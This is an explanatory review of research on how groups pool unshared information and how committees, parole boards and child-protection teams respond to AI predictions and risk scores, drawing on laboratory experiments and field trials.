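Discussion can also pull people away from an outside number. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, an experiment on anchoring, people chose alone, then in a group, then alone again. Groups were anchored much as individuals were, but their choices were further from the anchor than their members' first choices, and the members' choices stayed further away when they chose alone again. Part of the change might come simply from answering a second time.

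Minson and Mueller (2013) defend an earlier finding that pairs give an outsider's estimate less weight than individuals do. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt had argued that pairs are right to do so, because a pair's estimate contains two people's judgement and therefore deserves twice the weight of one outsider's. Minson and Mueller answer that the pairs lost much of the benefit of having two judgements because they talked before either person committed to a figure. The pairs' estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 for the averaged estimates of two people who had worked separately. Minson and Mueller calculate that a pair should have given an individual outsider's estimate about 53% of the weight, not the 33% implied by the critics' argument. The outsiders were other participants, not a model, but the result is a reminder that groups can also give a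 number too little weight.

### Facts that only one member has

In the anchoring experiments, the researchers did not hand different members different facts. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, did, and studied what happens to those facts in a meeting. They start from an example with eleven equally convincing facts, seven for one option and four for the other. Here it is with the options renamed for a three-member parole board:

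| | Facts for release | Facts for refusal | Better option on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 in the file, 2 that only she knows | 4 in the file | Refuse, 4 to 3 |
| Second member | 1 in the file, 2 that only he knows | 4 in the file | Refuse, 4 to 3 |
| Third member | 1 in the file, 2 that only she knows | 4 in the file | Refuse, 4 to 3 |
| The board, if all three share everything | 7 | 4 | Release, 7 to 4 |

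All three members arrive in favour of refusal, and each has read the evidence correctly. If they voted without discussion, they would unanimously make the wrong choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a case in which members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows.

Stasser and Titus tested a larger version on groups of four students, who had to choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that the others might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A.

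The discussion mostly strengthened members' initial views. Among students whose information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the meeting to 75% after it, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Members remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most of them had read those points at the start. In each of the seven groups that chose A, at least two of the four members had preferred him from the beginning.

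Part of the explanation is a matter of counting. If each member mentions any given fact she knows with probability r, and members do so independently, a fact that all n of them know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

while a fact that only one of them knows comes up with probability r. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, recorded what 116 groups of three students mentioned while solving a hidden profile. The groups brought up 55% of the facts that one member had and 79% of the facts that all three had. With r at 0.55 and three members, the formula predicts 91% for the shared facts. The counting alone is therefore more than enough to explain the gap, and nobody need have held anything back.

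The number of members who knew a fact beforehand explains less about how often groups repeated it. Once someone has mentioned a fact, everyone has heard it, yet groups repeated shared facts 2.22 times on average and unshared facts 1.78 times. Members may trust a fact more when they can confirm it themselves. But the shared facts in this experiment also tended to favour the candidates members already liked, and members repeated facts that supported their own preference more often than facts that did not, so the two causes are hard to separate.

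The gap appears well beyond these two experiments. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of teams. In the 23 that measured how groups divided their discussion, the correlation between a fact's being shared and the attention it received was 0.69, where zero would mean equal attention. The paper converts this to a difference of 1.38 standard deviations, though the usual formula would put it nearer 1.9, and both figures are very large. The correlation was 0.62 on tasks with a demonstrable answer and 0.86 on matters of judgement, although only four studies contributed to the second number. This may be because, as *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests, groups overlook less unshared information when they believe a provably correct answer exists. That belief gives them a reason to keep looking for evidence, whereas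 a group that seeks only agreement can stop once its members agree.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more information when their members were similar to each other. This complicates the usual case for mixed boards, because the teams with the most to gain from sharing seem to share less.

Experience does not appear to prevent groups from missing the best option when information is divided among their members. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hidden-profile task to 141 managing and supervisory board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Eight other board members who read the complete profiles all picked the same candidate for a management job. Of the 42 three-person groups that reached a decision with the information divided among them, only eight (19%) picked that candidate. In 35 groups, two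 or three members started with the same preference, and 29 of those groups adopted it. On average the groups were fairly confident that they had chosen well, but their confidence was not significantly related to whether they had.

### Disagreement before the discussion starts

Stasser and Titus expected groups to pool more information when their members disagreed at the outset, so they gave some groups information that split them between the two weaker candidates. But these groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information all pointed to B. However, dividing the information was an unreliable way to create disagreement, because people with the same facts can still prefer different candidates.

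Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this by recording students' preferences before the discussion. Each student read a share of the facts about four applicants for a pilot's job and wrote down a preference. The researchers then formed groups whose members either agreed or disagreed. Every group knew that each member had some unique information and that one applicant was clearly the best.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best applicant |
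|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Surprisingly, the groups in the second row, where members disagreed but nobody favored the right answer at the start, found it more often than the groups that agreed. The disagreement made them talk more, so that groups with some disagreement spent 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the information, while unanimous groups spent 15 minutes and brought up 54%. Members of one unanimous group announced their preferences, saw that they matched, and chose without mentioning any facts about the applicants. It made little difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

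The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and would not have been significant if one more unanimous group had decided correctly. The evidence for the rise to 62% is much stronger, but the researchers could not randomly assign which students would prefer the best applicant on partial information. Those students may have been better judges or more persuasive.

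The results for the Dutch board members are a reason not to expect too much. In seven of their groups, the three members each preferred a different candidate, so one member in each group preferred the right one, but none of these groups chose that candidate. If each group had had the students' 62% chance of choosing correctly, all seven would fail about once in 900 times. A likely reason is time. Coffeng and colleagues allowed 15 minutes, and most groups finished in under 12, whereas the students had no fixed limit. The board members also hadn't been told that their information differed. For a board with forty cases a day, eleven extra minutes on each would add more than seven hours.

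The idea that a dissenter can help without being right comes largely from the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who argued that hearing a minority view makes people think more widely and consider options neither side has proposed. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, experiments by Nemeth and others found that people exposed to dissent, particularly from a minority, produced more solutions to problems, and better and more creative ones. In this research, people often encountered the dissenting view alone, for instance on a sheet of paper, which is much easier than facing a colleague in person. An earlier group experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues (2002) found that groups with one dissenter talked for longer and learned more from each other, whether or not the dissenter was right. But learning more rarely led them to the best answer. They solved the hidden profile only 5% of the time, while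 the unanimous groups never solved it.

Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for an excessive desire to agree, is the best-known explanation of why groups suppress dissent. It is a reasonable hypothesis about some committees, but the evidence that it causes bad decisions is weak. Much of the research relies on people's ratings, made afterwards, of how much dissent there was. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the raters' own theories of what makes a group succeed can influence these ratings, so people may remember a meeting that ended in disaster as more conformist than it was. The studies also provide little evidence about whether the conformity or the bad decision came first. The hidden-profile results can occur without any desire for harmony, because decisive facts can stay out of the discussion when fewer members know them. Coffeng and colleagues mention groupthink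 as an explanation for the majority's success in their experiment, but they could not record the discussions, so they cannot tell whether members kept quiet to preserve agreement or never thought of the missing facts.

### A headline output as a shared fact

Nobody in these experiments saw a model's score, but a headline output is shared information in Stasser and Titus's sense. If their account is right, a board is likely to mention it early and return to it often, and to give less attention to the probation officer's news about the dead brother.

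A score can also create a hidden profile where there was none. In the same example of eleven facts, if the file contains the four unfavourable facts and four of the seven favourable ones, and each of the three members knows a different one of the remaining three, each member counts five facts for release and four against. The board would release the man without needing to talk. If the file also includes a score that points to refusal and deserves as much weight as two facts, each member counts five for release and six against, and arrives in favour of refusal. All the evidence together still favours release by seven to six. No one has given the score too much weight, but each member weighs it against only some of the favourable facts. The members now start the meeting in agreement, and only 7% of the student groups recovered from that position. This effect on members before they meet would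 fit with de Wilde and colleagues' finding that anchors work early, through individual preferences. If the score deserves as much weight as four facts, though, the full count is eight to seven for refusal, and the board is right to follow the score.

Researchers build hidden profiles so that the shared evidence misleads. In real files, members' private information may usually point the same way as the score, in which case a board loses little if members don't share it. The experiments show how groups handle hidden profiles, but not how often parole boards or risk committees face them. A score that contradicts what members already think could also help by prompting debate, as a dissenter can even when mistaken, although members can't argue with a score as they could with a person.

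Most of the participants were students who met once, for less than an hour, and in the hidden-profile experiments they had to work from memory. Standing committees may do better. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups containing people who knew each other did best when each member had clues of their own. The facts in these tasks were also deliberately similar in importance. A member may be more likely to raise a striking fact, such as a brother's death, than one more good point on a list of ten.

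A score also differs from the shared facts in these experiments. Members can weigh a fact like "able to concentrate for long periods" against other attributes, while a score of 72 already combines dozens of entries and is presented as accurate. Groups might therefore defer to it more than to an ordinary shared fact, or they might treat it as an outsider's opinion and discount it, as the pairs Minson and Mueller studied did with other people's estimates.

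## Experiments on groups that receive AI advice

In the most direct comparison so far, groups followed an AI's prediction more often than individuals did. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked online workers in the United States to predict whether real defendants had reoffended within two years, with help from COMPAS. Ninety-three people worked alone, and another 233 worked in 92 small groups, which discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

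All participants saw the same eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and current charge. They also saw COMPAS's prediction, which the researchers had reduced to "will reoffend" for scores of 5 to 10 and "will not" for lower scores, so participants couldn't tell a borderline case from an extreme one. They first practised on eight cases and learned how often they and COMPAS had been right, which was about 63% of the time for both. They then judged six more cases for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer.

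| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Matched COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Matched COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Answers that were right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not (p = 0.45). COMPAS was right on only 17 of the 30 cases from which the researchers drew the final six. What the groups gained by following it more often when it was right therefore nearly cancelled what they lost by following it more often when it was wrong. With a tool that was right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would have put the groups about seven points ahead in accuracy.

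The groups over-relied on COMPAS more than individuals did, in the strict sense that they followed its wrong predictions more often, but the experiment does not show that they gave it too much weight. In a pilot study, people who judged the same 30 cases without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time. Their judgments matched its predictions only 42% of the time, so seeing the prediction evidently influenced both individuals and groups. Participants in the main experiment did not record a judgment on the final cases before seeing the prediction, so the data cannot show which members it influenced.

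### Ties and tie-breakers

A simple rule for settling disagreements could explain nearly all of the difference between groups and individuals. Chiang and colleagues planned groups of three, but dropouts left them with 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Under the rule, groups of three take a majority vote, and pairs who disagree follow COMPAS. If members had decided independently and each had followed COMPAS as often as people did alone, this rule would have led groups to follow the tool 77% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. The actual figures were 76% and 68%.

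On this account, nobody found the prediction more convincing in a group than alone. The account is probably incomplete, because members looking at the same facts probably agree more often than the calculation assumes, which leaves fewer ties to break. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would be a good test.

The chat logs contain examples of the rule. In one group, a member thought a man would probably reoffend because stealing a car is a serious crime, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The first member then said they were not sure and gave way. Using the tool to break a tie is sensible if the tool does better than chance and the members' reasons are equally good, but this group stopped before anyone had compared the reasons.

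Many groups also started from COMPAS's prediction, sometimes with a first message that agreed with it. This was partly because the researchers opened every chatroom with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that stated the prediction. Later in the discussion, some members cited the prediction to support a view they had reached from the defendant's record, and some reminded the others of it. Others argued that COMPAS had made too many mistakes in the practice cases. Some groups never mentioned the prediction, though it may still have influenced their members' views.

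One member with a good reason could be enough to overrule COMPAS. In another group, one member first said that the case could go either way and that COMPAS predicted reoffending. A second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that he had committed the first as a juvenile. The other two immediately agreed with the objection. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the prediction when everybody has a weak opinion and reject it when somebody has a strong one. If so, the hypothetical probation officer who knows about the brother's death has a better chance of persuading her colleagues than the average results suggest.

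When groups correctly overruled COMPAS, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). Individuals were much less confident when they departed from the prediction than when they followed it, but groups were not. Having a colleague who agrees may restore the confidence that people lose when an AI contradicts them. But groups overruled COMPAS less often, so they may also have been more confident because they did it mainly in clearer cases.

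Discussion may also have reduced a racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. This difference was statistically significant, but groups and individuals did not clearly differ on the other four measures of fairness.

Chiang and colleagues also looked at cognitive diversity, which they measured from how each person had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge in an earlier set of cases. A group counted as diverse only if every pair of members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these factors. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79. But the diverse groups were no more accurate, and they tended to rate Black defendants as lower risk than defendants who differed only in race.

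These results provide little evidence about the usual argument for a mixed board, because the diversity was in people's beliefs about race and criminal charges, and every member had the same information. The measure also classifies pairs as diverse more easily than groups of three, where all three possible pairings have to pass the test. Many of the 13 diverse groups may therefore have been smaller. Chiang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

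### An AI member with a vote

In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) recorded committee members' opinions before and after they heard from an AI. They studied ten committees, each with two English teachers in China and an AI called AESER. Each committee ranked three school essays, and AESER's vote counted as much as a teacher's. A neural network scored the essays, while a hidden researcher decided when AESER spoke and selected most of its replies from templates.

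The teachers read and ranked the essays on their own. All three members then presented their rankings in random order. AESER quoted sentences from the essays as evidence and indicated when its ranking of two essays was uncertain. After up to 15 minutes of discussion, everyone voted separately.

Nine of the ten committees ended with the ranking AESER had proposed. The teachers' first rankings, rather than deference to AESER, explain most of this agreement. In eight committees, at least one teacher had privately chosen the same ranking as AESER, so that ranking already had a majority. In the other two, both teachers had disagreed with AESER. In one, the teachers got AESER to change its ranking, which its rules allowed when it was uncertain and both teachers wanted the change. In the other, both teachers adopted AESER's ranking.

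Seven teachers learned that their colleague and AESER had outvoted them. Five then switched to the majority's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. These changes could not affect the result, but the five switches turned two-to-one votes into unanimous ones, so the final votes in those committees did not show that a teacher had disagreed.

The teachers who switched often said that their colleague had persuaded them. One, however, still disagreed after her colleague had spoken, and began to doubt herself only when she saw that AESER's ranking matched her colleague's. People in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were also more likely to change their answer when every model opposed them. Half of the teachers said that AESER was more credible because it had learned from about a thousand essays. An outvoted teacher may have felt that many earlier markers disagreed too.

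Zheng and colleagues had no committees of three teachers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether an AI puts more pressure on a dissenter than another colleague would. It also cannot show whether the teachers were right to switch, because the essays had no correct ranking.

Twelve teachers said they valued AESER's questions, which made them reconsider their marks. But many complained that it could not understand an argument or follow where the discussion was going, and 11 of the 20 preferred to think of it as an assistant. That complaint is now out of date, since current language models can respond to objections and revise their answers. A more capable AI member might therefore have more influence than AESER did and also be easier to correct.

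An AI may sometimes be less intimidating than a senior colleague. One teacher estimated that experienced teachers usually have more than 90% of the influence in such meetings, and another admitted going along with them despite disagreeing. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members of Korean groups felt less isolated when an AI posted counterarguments, but they felt ignored when senior members dismissed a message an AI relayed for them.

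### A chatbot that has some of the facts

The teachers all read the same essays and the online workers all saw the same profiles, so no member had private information to withhold. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) added an AI to a hidden-profile task, in which the deciding facts are spread among the members. They adapted the pilot-selection task of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues and gave it to 81 student teams in Germany.

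Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had every fact about the four applicants. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only the facts that person would have had. It recommended one of the weaker applicants based on those facts. The students knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

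| Team | Number of teams | Mentioned unshared facts | Followed Alex's advice | Chose the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25 | 39% | – | 28% |
| Three people and a fully informed Alex | 28 | 79% | 79% | 68% |
| Two people and a partly informed Alex | 28 | 58% | 41% | 29% |

The fully informed chatbot helped a great deal, but it could list every fact and name the right applicant, so the team no longer had to solve the hidden profile. A risk score cannot remove the hidden profile for a parole board if a member knows something that is not in the data, such as the brother's death.

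The partly informed chatbot is a closer match because it gave advice without knowing what the two people knew. Its wrong advice did not make teams less accurate than teams in which a third person had the same facts. This is mildly reassuring, but with 28 teams, the 95% confidence interval around 29% is about 15% to 47%, so a sizeable effect in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

Students trusted the chatbot Alex slightly less and questioned it more when it had only part of the information, even though nobody had told them this. Zercher and colleagues think this was because it mentioned facts that no one else could confirm. When Alex had all the information, at least one student had read each fact it gave. For the same reason, a group could be suspicious of an accurate fact from a probation officer who is the only person to know about a prisoner's brother.

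Well over half of the teams with a partly informed Alex rejected its bad recommendation, but many of them then picked another weak applicant. In all eight teams that chose the best applicant, at least one member had preferred that applicant before the meeting. The same was true of six of the seven successful teams without AI. With a fully informed Alex, members' initial preferences did not predict whether the team would choose correctly.

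The recordings give little sign that Alex kept people from sharing facts, since teams with either version mentioned more unshared facts than teams without it, though some of those facts came from Alex. In teams with the partly informed version, the facts known only to Alex were discussed most, scoring 1.01 on the researchers' measure. Those known only to one person scored 0.58, and those known only to the other scored 0.36, which was significantly lower than Alex's score. Alex may have drawn attention away from what the people knew, or its facts may have needed more discussion because they were surprising.

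### A risk score in child-protection meetings

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial in which real teams saw a number as their main piece of advice, unlike the groups described above. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly determined whether the team could see a risk score for each family. The trial covered 4,681 children.

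The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It summarised the family's history with social services, most of which the workers could look up themselves, and did not use the new allegation. The team heard that allegation in full before someone, usually the supervisor, read out the score. Members then talked until they all agreed.

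The software also displayed the probability behind each score, but the teams seem to have discussed only the number out of 20. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Someone who heard only "15 out of 20" could easily have imagined a much higher risk than 14%.

Yet the teams investigated about as many families as before and, with or without the tool, were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones. They had good reasons not to simply follow the score, since state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent visit.

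Even so, the children whose teams could see the score did better. Their hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower (p = 0.068), and an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The evidence is not strong, because Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, and none of the six fell by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. One check supports their conclusion. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children whose teams should have had the score, and those children did no better than the control group.

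Teams with the score did not investigate more of the children it rated as high risk, so Grimon and Mills analysed the notes teams wrote during their meetings to see how else it could have helped. When teams had the score, their notes seemed to contain more about matters it left out or captured poorly, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and left them freer to think about the new allegation.

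If that is right, a shared signal brought out information that a team might otherwise have neglected, rather than crowding it out. But the notes are one member's summary of what the team said, so they cannot include doubts that a worker kept to herself, and a unanimous decision does not show whether anybody gave in. Grimon and Mills also cite a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues of a similar tool at another agency around the same time. Team discussions became slightly shorter in that trial, which had too little statistical power to show whether the tool affected children.

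The county's arrangements may explain part of the success. Before the trial, the workers had trained on examples in which following the score would be a mistake, and they knew which information the score used. Every team also had information that the model lacked. A board that sees a score on the first page and has little information beyond what the model used might respond differently.

### Public decisions and private votes

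A unanimous group decision can hide differences between members' views. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Better Together?*, asked people without technical training whether Austria's public employment service should use an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company had built the system for the service, which never used it. Twelve people decided alone and 31 decided in eight groups, after reading printed explanations of the data, the calculation and the political background. The groups were judging the system itself, so they received no AI advice. Each member voted anonymously before reading the explanations and again after the group had decided.

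Seven of the eight groups rejected the system. In the anonymous votes afterwards, seven of the 31 members disagreed with their group's decision. One group of five job-seekers rejected the system, even though three of them voted for it anonymously. The group had struggled with the explanations and talked little, and one member said, "Everything has already been said". Groups could attach conditions to a decision, so some of these votes may be less contradictory than they look.

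The group that accepted the system consisted of four retired volunteers, three of whom had first voted against it. One of them then argued that AI was coming whether they liked it or not. Another said yes for the sake of an overall solution but insisted that this was not a change of mind. A third said yes but was still leaning towards no. Schmude and colleagues considered calling this groupthink but decided against it, partly because the members were so open about their doubts.

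When the four voted anonymously a few minutes later, all chose yes. The two doubters may have persuaded themselves by then, or wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. Either way, a private vote taken only after a meeting can miss dissent that was obvious during it.

In another group, three of the four members moved in the opposite direction, from supporting the system to voting against it. They did so after one member, who had read how the system weighted its inputs, told the others that it marked down women but not men for caring duties. A single speaker changed both groups' decisions, but this speaker had evidence the others could check. The retired volunteers had concentrated on the explanations of the data and read little about the weights.

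The explanations did not make the groups better at the arithmetic. People working alone often calculated a fictional job-seeker's exact score, whereas every group only estimated it. Splitting up the reading let the groups cover more material, but sometimes no member had all the information needed for the calculation.

### Numbers, silence and dissent in one design

Few published experiments, if any, have shown groups different numbers for the same case and recorded both who spoke and what each member privately thought. Each existing study has some of these features.

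| Study | Who took part | What the AI showed | Opinions recorded before discussion | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Online workers, alone or in groups of two or three | Yes-or-no prediction | No | Inferred from chat logs |
| Zheng and colleagues | Pairs of teachers | Ranking with reasons | Yes | Measured from separate rankings before and after |
| Zercher and colleagues | Students in teams of two or three | Recommended applicant and facts | Yes | Inferred from first preferences and team decisions |
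| Grimon and Mills | Child-protection teams of about five | Score from 1 to 20 | No | Not measured |
| Schmude and colleagues | Groups of three to five without technical training | Explanations of a scoring system, no advice | Yes | Measured from anonymous votes before and after |

The laboratory groups also had little in common with a standing board. Chiang and colleagues' participants were anonymous strangers who met once, and their answers did not affect any prisoner's release. The systems were already old when the studies appeared. The COMPAS cases date from 2013 and 2014, and AESER could not hold a real conversation. The finding that groups follow an AI more than individuals do therefore rests mainly on one early experiment with a weak tool.

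The child-protection trial came closest to the missing experiment. Each worker could also have written down a view after hearing the allegation, before the supervisor opened the tool, and again after the team had agreed. The computer hid the score for a random set of families, so comparing the two answers would have shown whether workers changed their minds more often when the score was displayed.

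## Prison and parole boards that receive risk scores

In the Colorado trial, a computer randomly selected which child-protection teams saw a score. Something similar happened by accident at Pennsylvania's parole board in 2012, when some of its new risk forecasts arrived too late for the hearing. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compared the board's decisions with and without the forecasts. Berk had also worked on the forecasts, so the evaluation was not independent.

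The tool gave each prisoner one of three forecasts: a new arrest for a violent crime, a new arrest for some other crime, or no new arrest. It used a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each from a different random sample of past cases. Each tree votes for one outcome, and the outcome with the most votes becomes the forecast. Board members also saw a reliability band, based on how consistently the trees agreed. A value above 0.5 counted as high, from 0.4 to 0.5 as medium, and below 0.4 as low. Because there are three possible outcomes, a forecast can win with less than half the votes. If 38% of the trees vote for a violent arrest, 32% for another arrest and 30% for none, the board sees a forecast of "violent" with low reliability.

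The band measures a forecast's stability, not its accuracy, but it lets a board see when a particular forecast could easily have come out differently, which most tools don't show.

### What the Pennsylvania board did with the forecasts

From July to December 2012, some prisoners had their parole interviews before staff had the data for a forecast. The tool produced their forecasts too late for the board to use. Berk could therefore compare release rates among prisoners with the same forecast, according to whether board members had seen it. The late cases show roughly what the board would have decided without a forecast, which can't be determined just from how often the board's decisions matched the forecasts.

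The comparison has one serious flaw. Staff gave priority to prisoners whose files carried a flag showing that their current sentence was for a violent crime. The flag appeared on 54% of files with a forecast and 34% of those without. Most other characteristics were similar, although prisoners with late forecasts had more previous convictions on average (5.3 against 3.8).

Berk concentrates on 14,283 prisoners facing the board for the first time. The board released 62% of them without a forecast and 58% with one. A difference in how many prisoners were flagged for a violent current offence may explain about half of that gap. The board paroled 52% of flagged prisoners and 62% of the others, so a group in which the flag was 20 percentage points more common would have had a release rate about two points lower regardless of the forecasts. Berk therefore reports results for the two kinds of prisoner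 separately.

| Forecast and its reliability | No violent flag, forecast late | No violent flag, forecast seen | Violent flag, forecast late | Violent flag, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest, high | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Violent arrest, medium | 55% | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Violent arrest, low | 59% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
| Other arrest, high | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Other arrest, medium | 59% | 54% | 45% | 41% |
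| Other arrest, low | 65% | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| No arrest, high | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| No arrest, medium | 70% | 69% | 56% | 61% |
| No arrest, low | 71% | 73% | 54% | 58% |

Among prisoners without the flag who had a high-reliability forecast of a violent arrest, the board released 39% when it saw the forecast and 54% when it did not. When the forecast of a violent arrest had low reliability, the release rate was slightly higher if the board saw it. Members would produce this pattern if they gave weight to high-reliability forecasts and disregarded low-reliability ones, as the designers of the reliability band intended.

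The results for flagged prisoners are harder to explain that way. A high-reliability forecast of violence made no difference to them (40% against 41%), while a medium-reliability one was associated with a fall from 61% to 43%, the largest in the table. The flag may already have made members wary of these prisoners, which would explain why the high-reliability forecast added nothing, but not why the medium-reliability one was associated with a fall.

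Some of this may be due to chance. Berk does not give the number of prisoners behind each percentage, and his significance tests check whether release varied with the forecast, not whether seeing the forecast changed the decision. If each group had 100 prisoners, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54% and 39% about 3% of the time, and the table contains 18 such comparisons.

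Berk concludes that the overall pattern of releases did not change. Even when the forecasts were late, the board was less likely to release prisoners with worse forecasts, because its members were reading much of the same information. They already had a score from an interview-based questionnaire called the LSI-R, a typology of violent offenders and a points total from the state's parole guidelines. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding one more headline output to the several the board already had. It provides little evidence about what happens when a board that has relied on its own reading of the file receives a number for the first time.

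Berk also looked for changes in individual decisions. He trained a model on the decisions that the board made with forecasts, and used it to predict what the board would have decided with forecasts in the 5,153 cases where it had none. The predictions differed from the board's actual decisions for 17% of the releases and 48% of the refusals, and Berk cautiously infers that a substantial number of decisions might have been different. The inference is weak because these differences come to about 29% of cases, and the model misclassified about 30% of the board's decisions. It would have produced roughly as many differences if the forecasts had changed nothing.

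### Fewer arrests after release

Berk compared new arrests among prisoners released in 2011 and 2012 with those among prisoners released in 2013, when the forecasts were in general use. He followed each prisoner for two years and allowed for a gradual trend over time. The odds of an arrest for a violent crime, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of another kind of arrest fell by 19%. Both changes are statistically significant. Given Berk's starting odds, they imply that the share of parolees with a new arrest under supervision fell from about 35% to 30%.

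The drop in releases from 62 to 58 in every 100 hearings cannot by itself explain such a large improvement. About 21 of the original 62 would have had a new arrest. To bring the rate down to 30%, all four of the extra prisoners whom the board refused would have to come from those 21. No forecasting tool is that accurate, so either the board was also releasing some different prisoners or something else reduced arrests.

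Berk says the result may be too good to be true. The first table covers months when staff were still introducing the forecasts, and members may have used them more later. He knew of no other reform at the time, but parole supervision changes often, and such a change would look the same in these data. The results held for four different starting dates. When he allowed for more complicated trends over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to be significant.

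Even if the programme reduced arrests, the number in the file may not have been the cause. The board spent months learning why it needed forecasts and how to use them, and Berk thinks this may have led members to look harder at information they already had. They may have begun to distinguish prisoners likely to commit minor crimes from those likely to commit none. A shared signal would then have improved the members' own judgement, much as Grimon and Mills suggest one did in Colorado.

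### A risk table from 1993

In Spain, prison staff consult a number that is much older and cruder. Temporary release lets prisoners spend time outside to prepare for life after their sentence. After one of the men behind a notorious triple murder turned out to have escaped while on temporary release, the Ministry of Justice commissioned a formula to predict who would abscond. According to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases*, every prison under the national administration still uses it, in the form in which psychologists led by Miguel Clemente designed it in 1993. (Catalonia runs its own prisons and has its own tool.)

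The Risk Factor Table, or TVR in Spanish, involves no machine learning. Staff score a prisoner from 0 to 3 on ten factors, including foreign nationality, drug dependence, previous offences, earlier temporary releases and the distance from the prison to the place of release. Fixed weights turn the scores into a percentage. Between 20% and 35% counts as normal risk, and 40% or more as high. Clemente says that he wanted the scale to centre on 50% and that officials lowered it so that fewer prisoners would be let out. If so, whether a prisoner is rated "high" depends partly on how cautious the ministry was in the 1990s.

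The percentage is also easy to misread. The original study covered nearly 1,500 prisoners, of whom a third had never had temporary release, a third had returned from it and a third had absconded. Half of those released had therefore absconded, evidently because the researchers chose the sample that way. A formula fitted to such a sample can rank prisoners, but a result of 45% does not mean that 45 in 100 similar prisoners would abscond. The sample included only 62 women and only 83 prisoners from outside the European Union with no ties to Spain, yet the table gives that last group the maximum risk, whatever their other scores. Civio puts the table's accuracy at between 53% and 70%, depending on the level of risk.

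The prison's treatment board uses the table and works with psychologists, educators and social workers who know the prisoner. The prison service calls the table "just another tool", and people who take part in the decisions agree. María Yela, a prison psychologist since 1982, told Civio that boards refuse some prisoners with good scores and support others with bad ones. Ana Gordaliza, a social educator who speaks at board meetings but has no vote, said that boards often use the table to give "a slightly scientific whitewash" to a decision they have already made. She said that when a board thinks a foreign prisoner is ready, it leaves the table out and writes a fuller report about his host and his record with drugs.

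If she is right, the members base their decision on what they know and look for a number afterwards, so the number does not displace anything in their discussion. But hers is one person's view of one prison, and people anchored by a number do not usually notice it. Board members who see "70%" in the file before they meet may feel that they reached their own conclusion even if the number influenced them.

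### From the board to the court

The prison service's instructions require a treatment board to give special reasons only when it contradicts the table. The board must also include the table's result in its report to the prison supervisory court, which oversees temporary release, though Gordaliza's description suggests that boards do not always do this. Prisoners can appeal that court's decisions to a provincial court.

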